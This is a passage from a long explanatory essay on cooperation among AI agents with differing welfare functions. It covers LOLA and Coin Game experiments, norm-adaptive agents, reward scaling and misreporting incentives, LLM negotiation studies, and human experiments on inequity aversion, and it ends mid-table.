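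In the draft, LOLA agents averaged (2.69, 1.34) in self-play and (1.30, 0.70) in cross-play, so the total fell by half. The cross-play payoffs are close to those of the equilibrium in which both players choose concerts at random, about (1.33, 0.67). A pattern learned in one run, such as always playing B, often did not fit the pattern learned in another. Stastny and colleagues suggest that LOLA may learn to punish departures from its own pattern, so partners from different runs punish each other.

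In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, every cross-play pair trained with the same method cooperated. LOLA agents can cooperate with agents they did not train with when there is one obvious way to cooperate.

### Scoring cooperation without choosing a welfare function

To compare games, Stastny and colleagues needed a measure of success that did not favour either side's principle. Their normalised score first calculates, for each welfare function w in the experiment, how far the outcome gets from failure to the best result:

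[w(outcome) − w(failure)] / [best possible w − w(failure)]

The score is the largest of these fractions. It is 1 if the outcome is ideal under at least one of the functions and 0 if cooperation fails completely. The next table shows the score for Bach or Stravinsky, using average payoffs and b = 1/2 as an example.

| Outcome | Fraction under utilitarian welfare | Fraction under inequity-averse welfare | Normalised score |
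|---|---|---|---|
| Always B: (4, 1) | 1 | 0.88 | **1** |
| Half and half: (3, 1.5) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Always S: (2, 2) | 0.80 | 1 | **1** |
| Random choices: (1.33, 0.67) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Never meeting: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high score means that little was wasted, but it does not show which agent's principle prevailed. A compromise scores slightly lower than an outcome that fully follows either agent's principle.

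By this measure, agents trained separately usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coins. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different functions did much worse.

### Why one arrangement fails and the other works

The results are less uniform in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, where the players collect a Cooperation coin together or one of them takes a Disagreement coin alone. The table gives the average normalised scores of separately trained agents, with player 1 in the rows and player 2 in the columns. "Either" means that the agent accepts both welfare functions, as explained below.

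| Player 1 | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequity-averse | Player 2 either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | **0.12** | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is inequity-averse, they score only about 0.12. With the roles reversed, the pair scores 0.92, higher than the 0.82 that two utilitarians score. Averaging the two mixed pairs would give 0.52 and hide that only the first one fails.

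The failure probably comes from one agent retaliating against an action that is fair under the other's welfare function. This is an inference from the scores, and it requires player 1 to be the one who gains more from the Cooperation coin. An inequity-averse player 2 would then sometimes take the Disagreement coin to catch up. A utilitarian player 1 would treat this as a forbidden action that benefits player 2, and retaliate until neither collected much. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents in this game punishing actions that served an impartial welfare function.

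With the roles reversed, player 1 is willing to let player 2 take the coin, but player 2 does not want to. Neither gains by departing from the other's norm, so neither has reason to retaliate. The lack of retaliation alone would not produce a score of 0.92, because the players would collect nothing in rounds where player 1 stood aside and player 2 did not take the coin. If this happened in a quarter of the rounds, the utilitarian fraction would fall to 0.75. Either the inequity-averse policy rarely stands aside, or player 1 joins player 2 when it sees player 2 heading for the Cooperation coin.

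If player 2 were the advantaged party, the scores would be much harder to explain. The pair that scored 0.12 would be a weaker party asking for nothing extra and an advantaged party willing to give more, while the pair that scored 0.92 would be one in which one side takes and the other objects. The comparison with Bach or Stravinsky also supports the retaliation account, because in that game nobody retaliates and it makes no difference which player has which welfare function.

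Switching off player 1's retaliation would test this explanation directly. If it is right, the failing pair's score should rise sharply.

LOLA agents show no such contrast in this game, because most of them learned a fairly equal division. Stastny and colleagues labelled the runs that came slightly closer to the highest total as utilitarian, but pairing agents from those runs with agents from the others caused little additional failure.

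### Checking for a difference of principle

The paper's remedy is an agent that accepts a set of welfare functions instead of just one. The agent starts with one function from the set. If its partner departs from the corresponding norm, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from its own set. It retaliates only if it detects a defection that a different welfare function does not explain. Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for policies that can follow different norms in different circumstances.

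In Bach or Stravinsky, this almost eliminates the failure as long as the two sets overlap. Suppose both agents accept both functions and each draws B or S with equal probability, drawing again after every missed meeting. They meet with probability 1/2 in each round, so on average they miss once before they meet, and then they stay at that concert. If one agent accepts only S, the other also misses once on average before it draws S.

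In the Coin Game, pairs with at least one norm-adaptive agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95. The failing pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when player 2 became adaptive and to 0.91 when player 1 did. This fits the retaliation account, since the score rose more when the agent that would have retaliated became adaptive.

Accepting more welfare functions did not help every pair. Two utilitarians scored 0.82, but the score fell to 0.69 when player 2 also accepted the inequity-averse function, even though Stastny and colleagues argue that adding functions to an agent's set leaves neither player worse off. Player 2 may sometimes have started with the inequity-averse function and taken a coin, which led player 1 to retaliate before player 2 had switched functions. The table has no error margins, so smaller differences, such as 0.91 versus 0.95, may be noise.

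The check can show which norm a partner's behaviour fits, but not the partner's motive. In the earlier illustration of this game, player 2 averages 1 under the utilitarian norm and 2 if it may take in half the rounds. A selfish player 2 would therefore gain by imitating an inequity-averse agent, and a flexible player 1 would accept the imitation as an honest disagreement over norms.

### What flexibility costs

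If one agent accepts either welfare function and its partner accepts only one, both will follow the one the partner accepts. The 2021 draft illustrates this with a protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Before play, each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the two sets overlap, the agents draw a function at random from the overlap and both follow it. Otherwise, each follows a default policy, which favours B for player 1 and S for player 2.

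| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: utilitarian only | Player 2: inequity-averse only | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Inequity-averse only | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Either | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

(The draft's prose gives the payoffs after a failure as (1.0, 0.3) instead of (0, 0), which would not change the argument.)

If both agents accept either function, they average (3, 1.5) and never fail to meet. But this is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and player 2 could get 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one. If both do so, they get nothing.

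Accepting only the function that favours the other side is never better than accepting either, so each principal has two options: insist on the function that favours its own side, or be flexible and accept either. This makes the game a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. In one equilibrium player 1 insists and player 2 is flexible, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each principal insists with probability 1/3, so they fail to agree one time in nine and their payoffs average about (2.67, 1.33). Both would do better than in this third equilibrium if both were always flexible.

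An agent can also be partly flexible. In the next table, both agents draw again after every missed meeting, but not always with equal chances.

| Player 1's chance of choosing B | Player 2's chance of choosing B | Chance that they settle on B | Average number of missed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.6 |
| 100% | 0% | They never meet | All |

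Player 1 loses nothing by leaning towards B if player 2 has no leaning of its own. If both lean towards their preferred concert, neither gains an advantage and they fail to coordinate in more rounds.

When the players' interests coincide, flexibility has no such disadvantage. Stastny and colleagues apply the same protocol to a game in which both players get 1 whenever they choose the same action. In this game, accepting either action is always at least as good as insisting on one.

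The random draw has its own problems. The agents might disagree about the probabilities, which would create another bargaining problem. The draw can also give both agents less on average than they could get from another available outcome. On the curved frontier used earlier, an even draw between the utilitarian outcome (3.58, 0.89) and the equal outcome (1.79, 1.79) averages about (2.68, 1.34), but (2.83, 1.41) is better for both agents.

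### A limit on unexploitable policies

In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues argue that the trade-off remains even if the agents can communicate. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose player 1 follows a utilitarian equilibrium policy and player 2 an inequity-averse one.

1. In the utilitarian equilibrium, player 2 gets 1. Because it is an equilibrium, player 2 cannot get more than 1 against player 1's policy, whatever it does.
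2. In the inequity-averse equilibrium, player 1 gets 2. By the same reasoning, player 1 cannot get more than 2 against player 2's policy.
3. Together, the two policies can therefore achieve at most (2, 1).

The players could reach this limit by meeting at B in a third of the rounds, meeting at S in another third and missing each other in the rest. This is much better than never meeting, but alternating between the concerts would give them (3, 1.5).

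To do better against an inequity-averse partner, player 1 would have to accept S more often. Player 2 would then get more than 1 by insisting on S, so any partner that had been willing to accept B would have a reason to insist on S too. A policy that does better under disagreement than the limit allows can therefore be exploited.

The paper states the limit more broadly, claiming that each player can get at most the smaller of its two equilibrium payoffs. The argument supports this only if each agent's welfare function favours its own principal. Suppose instead that player 1 is inequity-averse and starts at S, but goes to B whenever player 2 went to B in the previous round. Player 2 gets less at B than at S, so it cannot exploit this, and always playing S is still an equilibrium when both agents are inequity-averse. If player 2 is utilitarian, they fail to coordinate in the first round and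 then both play B forever. With a discount factor of 0.96, player 1 averages 3.84, above the stated limit of 2.

This exception may explain why only one of the mixed pairs failed in the Coin Game. When each agent's principle favours the other agent, giving way does not encourage exploitation.

Without coordination, payoffs can be far below the limit. Proposition 1 in the appendix concerns repeated games in which each welfare function has an optimal pair of deterministic policies. Suppose each agent follows its own norm until the other departs from it, then permanently switches to the action that most restricts the other's reward. Two agents with the same norm never trigger the switch, so these policies still maximise their welfare functions. Agents with different norms both trigger it, and from some point on neither gets more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its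 reward.

In Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 restricts player 2 by always playing B, and player 2 restricts player 1 by always playing S. If only one of them did this, the other could still get a payoff of 1 or 2 per round, but when both do it, both get 0. The proposition shows that such unforgiving policies exist, but it doesn't show that agents tend to learn them. The mixed pairs in the draft got 0 without any retaliation.

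Principals could avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function before training. Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to become intractable as systems grow more complex, so they call for methods that capture most of the benefit with little communication. Some failures also remain when agents share a welfare function. In the Coin Game, separately trained utilitarians scored 0.82.

### Negotiators that use language

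Later work still treats this as an open problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) identifies bargaining problems as especially prone to miscoordination, because each player may use a strategy from a different efficient equilibrium. Language models might be able to discuss the disagreement itself. Stastny and colleagues had suggested training agents to deliberate together about the principles for choosing an equilibrium, including the axioms behind the bargaining solutions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that negotiating agents make commitments to each other based on values, but leaves open how to formalise these commitments so that they guarantee cooperation.

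Most experiments with language models have paired a fair agent with a selfish one, rather than with one that maximises the total. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of the model Gemma3-12B negotiate over road space, one for autonomous vehicles and one for human drivers. They told each agent either to maximise its own side's share or to consider the needs of both sides. The agents reached an agreement if, within five rounds, their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

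The agents reached agreement in 69.4 percent of 1,080 trials, and generally more often when at least one agent was fair. In every breakdown, an agent at some point responded to pressure or dismissal by raising its claim, which happened in only 2.7 percent of the agreements. Zhou and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that raising claims causes breakdowns. Part of the link comes from the setup, since higher claims are harder to fit on one road.

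In a companion study, *Sharing the Road* (2026), pairs of fair agents agreed in 99.26 percent of trials, but only 72.59 percent of the results were efficient, measured by how much road they used. Two accommodating agents can both claim too little, and under Zhou and colleagues' rules nobody gets the unclaimed space. As in the Coin Game, it also mattered which party had which objective. When only one agent was fair, the agreement rate differed by 28.89 percentage points depending on which side that agent represented, or by 15.56 points if the agents received no background knowledge about traffic.

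An equal split is another way to avoid disagreement, but it can be wasteful when the agents need different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiated over shared resources for projects with different requirements. Both agents requested the same quantity of a resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and 48.8 percent of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split resources equally in 15.9 percent of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 10.7 percent, so models from different companies can differ in how often they split equally even when nobody has assigned them a welfare function.

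The advantage of stubbornness also appears in newer experiments. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) tested simulated agents on a game with the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky. One type always played its best response and had no reason to change course when it received no reward. It got its preferred equilibrium against every learning agent because the learners adapted to it. But stubbornness can backfire. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), language models playing a repeated version of the game usually coordinated, but coordination dropped sharply when they were given selfish personalities.

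Language models may be especially easy to exploit if they tend to agree. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared Bayesian agents, people and language models in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents, which calculate from probabilities, pursued the largest surplus and often rejected offers. People made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Negotiations with an agent that accepts most offers will seldom break down, but whoever it represents may get a poor share.

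Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, study something closer to a disagreement of principle. They gave one language model documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, and had it negotiate over three rounds how to divide hospital resources among eight patients. Its partner had either no assigned framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. They chose problems in which no single allocation was best under every framework.

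Chaki and colleagues found that the final joint allocation sometimes met fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone, and that the agent with an ethical framework partly moderated a biased partner. However, agents did not consistently follow the framework they had been given. The experiment also did not pair a utilitarian agent with an egalitarian one, so it does not show whether two such agents could reach an agreement through discussion.

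## Should agents with unequal prospects be held to equal rewards?

In most experiments where inequity aversion raised total welfare, every agent had the same opportunities, so a gap in rewards was a reasonable sign that the richer agent had taken too much or contributed too little. Demir and colleagues argue in *Fairness over Equality* that the gap is no longer a reliable sign when agents differ in what they can earn. Two agents can cooperate equally well and still receive different rewards, and penalizing the difference can push the poorer one to defect.

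Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 2 has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each player's reward is minus their years in prison. The last column shows where each reward lies between that player's worst (0) and best (1).

| Choices | Rewards | Position in own range |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (−1, −6) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Only player 1 defects | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |
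| Only player 2 defects | (−3, −5) | (0, 1) |
| Both defect | (−2, −7) | (0.33, 0.33) |

Player 2 is behind in every row, even when it defects against a cooperator. Suppose it dislikes being behind with weight α. Against a cooperator, it gets −6 − 5α by cooperating and −5 − 2α by defecting. It therefore gains 1 + 3α by defecting, and this gain grows as it dislikes being behind more. A dislike of being ahead can still lead player 1 to cooperate with a cooperator, if the weight on that dislike is above 1/3.

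This is an objection to using a gap as evidence of defection. The gap may still be bad in itself. Someone could think the extra five years are unjust, or well deserved, regardless of how the two players behave.

### Coins and Harvest with unequal agents

Demir and colleagues tested existing methods on unequal versions of Coins and Harvest. In their Coins, the high-reward agent earns 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when the other agent takes its coin; the low-reward agent earns 0.5 and loses 1. Their Harvest has five agents of each type, who earn 1.5 or 0.5 per apple. A hit from the beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

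Two other versions give the agents equal rewards but unequal abilities. In Coins, when one of the agents takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. In Harvest, half the agents have a wider beam.

Each agent learned separately, over ten training runs. The table compares selfish agents with agents that had either inequity aversion or social value orientation. Social value orientation penalises departures from a target division of rewards, which here was an equal one.

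| Game | Selfish | Inequity aversion | Social value orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Took any coin; returns near zero | Some cooperation | Little improvement |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Exhausted the apples | Low-reward agents stopped moving | Low-reward agents targeted richer ones |
| Coins, unequal abilities | Took any coin | Better than selfish | Less cooperative than the revised method |
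| Harvest, unequal abilities | Frequent attacks, especially by agents with the wider beam | Higher returns, but a wider gap between the two types | Wider differences between the types than under the revised method |

The evidence of targeting in Harvest is indirect. Both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents aimed at them because removing a richer agent narrows the gap in rewards.

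They attribute the low-reward agents' immobility to the large penalty for being behind, but it should make eating more attractive. With the α of 3 that Demir and colleagues used in Harvest, an agent that trails each of five richer agents by 2 loses about 3.3 at every step. Eating an apple earns it 0.5 and reduces the penalty by about 0.8. The agents therefore probably stop because they fail to learn this. Most of the penalty depends on what the others eat, which makes it hard for an agent to detect the benefit of its own actions.

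### Three changes

The first change is to compare each agent's smoothed reward with its own range so far in the episode:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

Suppose the high-reward agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 9 and is now 6, while the low-reward agent's has ranged from 0 to 3 and is now 2. The raw gap is 4, but both agents are two-thirds of the way up their range, so neither receives a penalty. The scaling affects only the penalty, so agents still receive their ordinary rewards.

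Demir and colleagues also multiply each agent's penalties by a weight φ. They argue that agents with advantages, or with more influence over the environment, should meet a stricter standard, much as people with higher incomes pay higher rates under progressive taxation.

Finally, agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at every step. Each agent learns the scaled rewards of the agents within its field of view. For those out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see.

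With all three changes, inequity-averse agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster. In Harvest with unequal rewards, agents of both types gathered apples, and the apparent targeting of richer agents disappeared. In the versions with unequal abilities, the changes also sped up cooperation in Coins and made the two types of agent in Harvest behave more alike.

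### What the experiments leave open

Demir and colleagues tested the three changes only together, so the experiments cannot show which one was responsible for the improvement. In Coins, each agent sees the whole board, so using local information makes no difference. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types had similar reward ranges, so correcting for a difference in range cannot explain much of the improvement.

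The weights φ may matter a good deal. Demir and colleagues set them by hand for each type of agent, whereas the original methods used the same penalty weights for everyone. A comparison with the original inequity aversion, changed only to give each type its own weight, would have been useful.

The chosen values of the weight φ also do not follow one principle. In Coins with unequal rewards, φ under inequity aversion is 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward agent. The larger weight goes to the agent with the advantage in earnings, although the low-reward agent has more influence, since it makes the other lose 3 by taking a coin and loses only 1 when the other does the same. But in the version with unequal abilities, the agent that can change which coins appear has the lower weight, 8 compared with 13.5.

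Another weakness of the observed range is that it depends on how the other agents behave. If a partner keeps an agent's rewards low throughout an episode, the agent's highest smoothed reward is also low. The agent can then look successful relative to that maximum, and the method would miss the exploitation it should detect.

### Equal shares among unequal people

People who contribute to a common fund face a similar problem. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one two-player game, the players receive 36 and 12 units in each round. If they contribute 24 between them, each gets a reward of 20. They could share the cost in at least three ways:

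| What is equal | Contributions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount given | 12 and 12 | 44 and 20 |
| Share of income given | 18 and 6 | 38 and 26 |
| Final payoff | 24 and 0 | 32 and 32 |

The total is 64 in every row, so the players disagree only about how to divide it. Equal payoffs are not sustainable, because the richer player could give nothing and keep 36. Equal shares are sustainable, and giving half of one's income was the most common pattern in the experiments. Like the standard of Demir and colleagues, this pattern measures each player against their own means and leaves the richer player ahead.

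Unequal incomes still made this game harder. Many groups gave too much or too little in the early rounds, and total payoffs were lower than with equal incomes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the richer player may think equal amounts are fair while the poorer player prefers equal shares.

In another kind of game, unequal incomes can help both players. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues multiply each player's contribution by that player's productivity and divide the total equally. Suppose the productivities are 1.9 and 1.3, the players receive 48 units of income between them per round, and both contribute everything. Each gets 38.4 units if their incomes are equal and 42 if the more productive player receives 36 of the 48.

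Cooperation is also easier to sustain with the unequal incomes, requiring at least a 23 percent chance of another round, compared with 37 percent for equal incomes. If the less productive player has the 36 units, no chance is high enough, because that player always gains by holding back. With these productivities, full cooperation is also impossible once the more productive player has over 13 times the other's income. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with this kind of game, pairs earned the most when the more productive player had the larger income.

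### A taking that the plan allows

An agent that takes extra because it resents being behind is doing something different from one that follows a shared plan. In Coins with unequal rewards, the low-reward agent gains 0.5 by taking a coin that costs the other 3. The total falls by 2.5. As long as the high-reward agent stays ahead, the gap falls by 3.5. A joint objective therefore favours the taking only if

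3.5b > 2.5

which means an inequity weight b above about 0.71. If the owner would otherwise have collected the coin, the total falls by 4 and the gap by 5, so b would have to exceed 0.8.

The low-reward agent's private preference has no such threshold. A selfish agent already gains 0.5 by taking the coin, and any dislike of being behind adds to that gain. With the settings Demir and colleagues used in Coins, the penalty on smoothed rewards is equivalent to a weight of about 0.42 on the lasting gap. An agent that remains behind then gains about 2 by taking the coin, four times as much as a selfish agent.

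In the earlier illustration with the Disagreement coin, player 2 gained 2 and player 1 lost 4, and a joint objective allowed this when b was above 1/3. With b = 0.5, a shared plan would allow player 2 to take that coin but would forbid taking the partner's coin in Coins, while a private dislike of being behind encourages both. A partner that knows the plan can also tell when the other agent should stop taking coins. If the other agent is acting on a private dislike of being behind, the partner has no such guide and may reasonably treat the behavior as defection.

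If the high-reward agent takes the other's coin, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so the total rises by 0.5. The total rises by the same amount if the owner collects the coin. Maximising the total therefore gives the high-reward agent no reason to leave the other's coins alone, but any positive b gives it one.

### How much depends on units

Dividing each agent's rewards by what it earns per coin removes this odd result. Each agent then gains 1 from any coin it takes and loses 2 when the other takes one of its coins, as in the original Coins, so the version with unequal rewards is the original game in different units.

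If a programmer chose the rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 arbitrarily, there is no real inequality to correct. If the rewards are in dollars, one principal earns three times as much as the other from the same cooperation, and someone who values equality could want some of that money to be shared. Scaling each agent's rewards by its own range removes this inequality whether or not it is real.

The conflict between total reward and equality in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky also depends on the units. Dividing each player's payoffs by that player's best, 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, turns (4, 1) into (1, 0.5) and (2, 2) into (0.5, 1). The two outcomes now have the same total and the same gap, although the players still prefer different concerts. An even mixture of the two gives each player 0.75, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

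Scaling from worst to best also has a weakness, because it depends on outcomes nobody would choose. The next table adds an outcome that is bad for one player and no better than a missed meeting for the other.

| Scale | Both play B | Both play S | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | B |
| Worst to best | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | Neither |
| Worst to best, with (−4, 0) also possible | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 1) | S |
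| Worst to best, with (0, −2) also possible | (1, 0.75) | (0.5, 1) | B |

In the third row, player 1 could lose 4, which doubles its range and halves the scaled difference between its two concerts, so player 2's preference decides the outcome. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that such scaling is generally sensitive to inferior options. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises the related worry that this scaling invites extortion, since the scale depends on how badly things could go for someone.

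The observed ranges that Demir and colleagues use have a similar problem. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 9 and is now 6, which scales to 0.67. If its partner had robbed it earlier and pushed its lowest value to −6, the same reward of 6 would scale to 0.8, and the agent would look better off for having been robbed.

### Who sets the scale?

Principals that choose their own units can influence the result. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, points out that maximising the sum favours whoever reports the largest numbers, while maximising the smallest payoff favours whoever reports the smallest. Scaling everyone's payoffs by a common rule removes this advantage, but someone has to choose the rule.

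*Intertheoretic utility comparison* looked for a principled rule and found none that was better in every respect. The economist Amartya Sen objected that scaling from worst to best is no fairer than setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their values add up to 1. Suppose player 1 likes only one of five options, while player 2 likes the other four equally. Scaling from worst to best produces a tie among all five options. Under Sen's alternative, player 1's favourite scores 1 and each of the other four scores 0.25.

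*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalising the variance of each party's values is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. It also warns against setting a new scale for every decision. With only two options, scaling from worst to best turns the sum into a majority vote. If three parties rank three options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so agents that rescaled at every choice could move from A to C to B and back to A.

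Economists have long doubted that preferences alone can show whether one person gains more than another. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) offers a test for when treating utilities as comparable is justified. The parties need a common unit, meaning a change to the outcome that raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever they start. For example, if one more dollar always adds 1 to each party's utility, the dollar can serve as the unit.

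The test often allows several units, and the choice of unit can determine the welfare function. In Bach or Stravinsky, if the unit is one point of reward, B has the higher total, 5 to 4. If the unit is a doubling of one's payoff, payoffs of 4, 2 and 1 count as 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Both concerts then score 2, and maximising the sum of utilities is the same as maximising the Nash product. Caradonna and Raines show that the ordinary sum, the sum scaled from worst to best, and Nash welfare can all be sums of comparable utilities in different units. Choosing between them takes a further economic or moral judgement. Under the theory, these utilities also need not measure how people feel.

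Two companies bargaining over a price can reasonably use money as the common unit. If one company's agent is also rewarded for speed or goodwill, its designer has decided what those are worth in money, and the other company has no obvious reason to accept that valuation.

Aziz proves a guarantee that does not depend on comparing the parties. If an outcome achieves 90 percent of the highest scaled total, no other outcome can give every party over 11 percent more, whatever their true units. This limits waste but does not determine how the rewards should be divided.

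### The incentive to misreport

A fixed scale prevents a principal from gaining by multiplying all its numbers, but not from exaggerating how much it prefers its favourite. Suppose the players of Bach or Stravinsky can also meet at a third concert, C, for payoffs of (3.4, 1.7). An arbitrator puts each player's reported payoffs on the same worst-to-best scale, picks the concert with the highest total, and breaks ties by coin toss. If both players report honestly, C wins with a total of 1.7, against 1.5 for each of the other two.

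Either player can do better by claiming that every concert except its favourite is worthless. The table shows their true payoffs.

| | Player 2 is honest | Player 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is honest | (3.4, 1.7) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1 exaggerates | (4, 1) | (3, 1.5) |

Each player gains by exaggerating in its report no matter what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had been honest, so the reporting is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. More generally, according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any rule that always selects a Pareto-optimal outcome and makes nobody a dictator will sometimes reward lying.

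The damage can be far greater than in this example. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies systems that learn a policy from several people's stated preferences. It constructs a case in which one person's false report cuts total welfare from close to the maximum to almost nothing, although the liar gains very little. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that limits what a group can gain from lying, though it does not prevent lying. In the equilibrium it analyses, every group still reports its first choice truthfully.

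Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume that agents know each other's rewards, because there are obstacles to disclosing them honestly. The local method of Demir and colleagues also relies on honesty, because agents pass on their own scaled rewards and their estimates of others'. Suppose both agents in Coins are at 0.9 of their range, but the low-reward agent reports 0.2. With Demir and colleagues' weights, the high-reward agent would lose 0.84 at every step for being ahead, more than half of what it earns from a coin. Agents could instead compare something both can observe, such as how many coins each has collected, but this does not show how much a coin is worth to either principal.

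## Do people and language models give up total welfare for equality?

A designer who has settled on units still has to choose an inequity weight b. One guide is how people trade total welfare for equality. In experiments with real money, many people give up part of the total for a more equal result, but few pay just to reduce someone else's earnings.

### Choosing for oneself and for others

Fehr and Schmidt's evidence for a dislike of inequality came largely from games such as the ultimatum game. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, object that such games mix two motives. A responder who rejects a low offer may want to make the payoffs equal or to punish the proposer for behaving unfairly. Charness and Rabin designed 29 games to separate these motives. In 1998 and 1999, 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley made 1,697 decisions in these games.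 A payoff of 100 was worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley.

The table shows four choices between equality and a larger total. It lists the first player's payoff first and gives the value of b at which the two options have equal inequity-averse welfare. The bystander was a third person who did not know their own payment.

| Who chose | Equal option | Option with the larger total | b at which they tie | Chose the equal option |
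|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | (400, 400) | (1,200, 0) | 0.33 | 82% |
| Bystander | (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 0.87 | 46% |
| Second player | (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 0.87 | 51% |
| Second player | (400, 400) | (750, 400) | 1 | 31% |

Like a designer, the bystanders had no stake in the division. Most gave up a third of the total to avoid leaving one player with nothing, and nearly half gave up 29 percent of it to close a gap of 375. If a straight-line penalty describes these choices, the typical bystander's b was between 0.33 and 0.87. The two groups had only 22 and 24 members, so this is a rough estimate.

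In the third row, the equal option gives the second player 25 more, so a selfish player and a player who dislikes inequality would both choose it. Yet about half the second players gave up the 25 so that the other player, who would end up ahead of them, could have 350 more.

The last row is a case of levelling down, since choosing equality takes 350 from the first player and helps nobody. A joint objective favours it only if b is above 1. But a second player who dislikes being behind even slightly would choose it, because it costs them nothing. None of 36 second players levelled down when stopping the first player from getting 800 meant giving up their own 200.

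Across all the games, second players who could harm the first player without gaining anything did so 15 percent of the time when it reduced inequality and 22 percent of the time when it increased inequality. Charness and Rabin doubt that this exact pattern would hold in other games, but conclude that a wish for equality is a poor explanation of such harm. In their view, people care about the total and especially about whoever has least. Between two parties, caring about both ranks outcomes the same way as inequity-averse welfare with b below 1. These results therefore give designers a reason not to set b above 1, but they are compatible with a smaller b.

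### Economists and everyone else

With three people, it is easier to distinguish a dislike of inequality from concern for whoever has least. In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel asked students in Berlin to choose among three divisions of money. In the two games below, the chooser was person 2, whose own payoff was the same in each division. The last column averages the gaps between people as Fehr and Schmidt's formula does.

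| Chooser's position | Largest total | Intermediate | Most equal | b at which all three tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | (14, 4, 5) | (11, 4, 6) | (8, 4, 7) | 0.67 |
| In the middle | (21, 9, 3) | (17, 9, 4) | (13, 9, 5) | 0.60 |

When the chooser was the poorest, 60 percent picked the largest total and 33 percent picked the most equal division. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that a dislike of inequality played no major part in their results.

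Their most striking evidence came from a game with the options (16, 8, 5), (13, 8, 3) and (10, 8, 1). Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that anyone who dislikes inequality will choose the last option, because the richest person's payoff is then closest to the chooser's. Only one person in 30 chose it. But this result counts only against a self-centered dislike of inequality, in which people compare only themselves with others. An impartial penalty that also counts the gap between the other two would favour the last option only if b were above 5.

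Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that the Berlin participants were students of economics and business. The researchers repeated the two games in the table with other groups.

| Group | Poorest chooser: largest total | Poorest chooser: most equal | Middle chooser: largest total | Middle chooser: most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students, Berlin | **60%** | 33% | **40%** | 37% |
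| Economics and business students, Munich | **58%** | 28% | **66%** | 23% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | **53%** | 31% | **53%** | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 25% | **54%** | 27% | **58%** |
| Other students, Zurich | 22% | **56%** | Not tested | Not tested |
| Other students and finance employees, Zurich | 33% | **52%** | 38% | **48%** |

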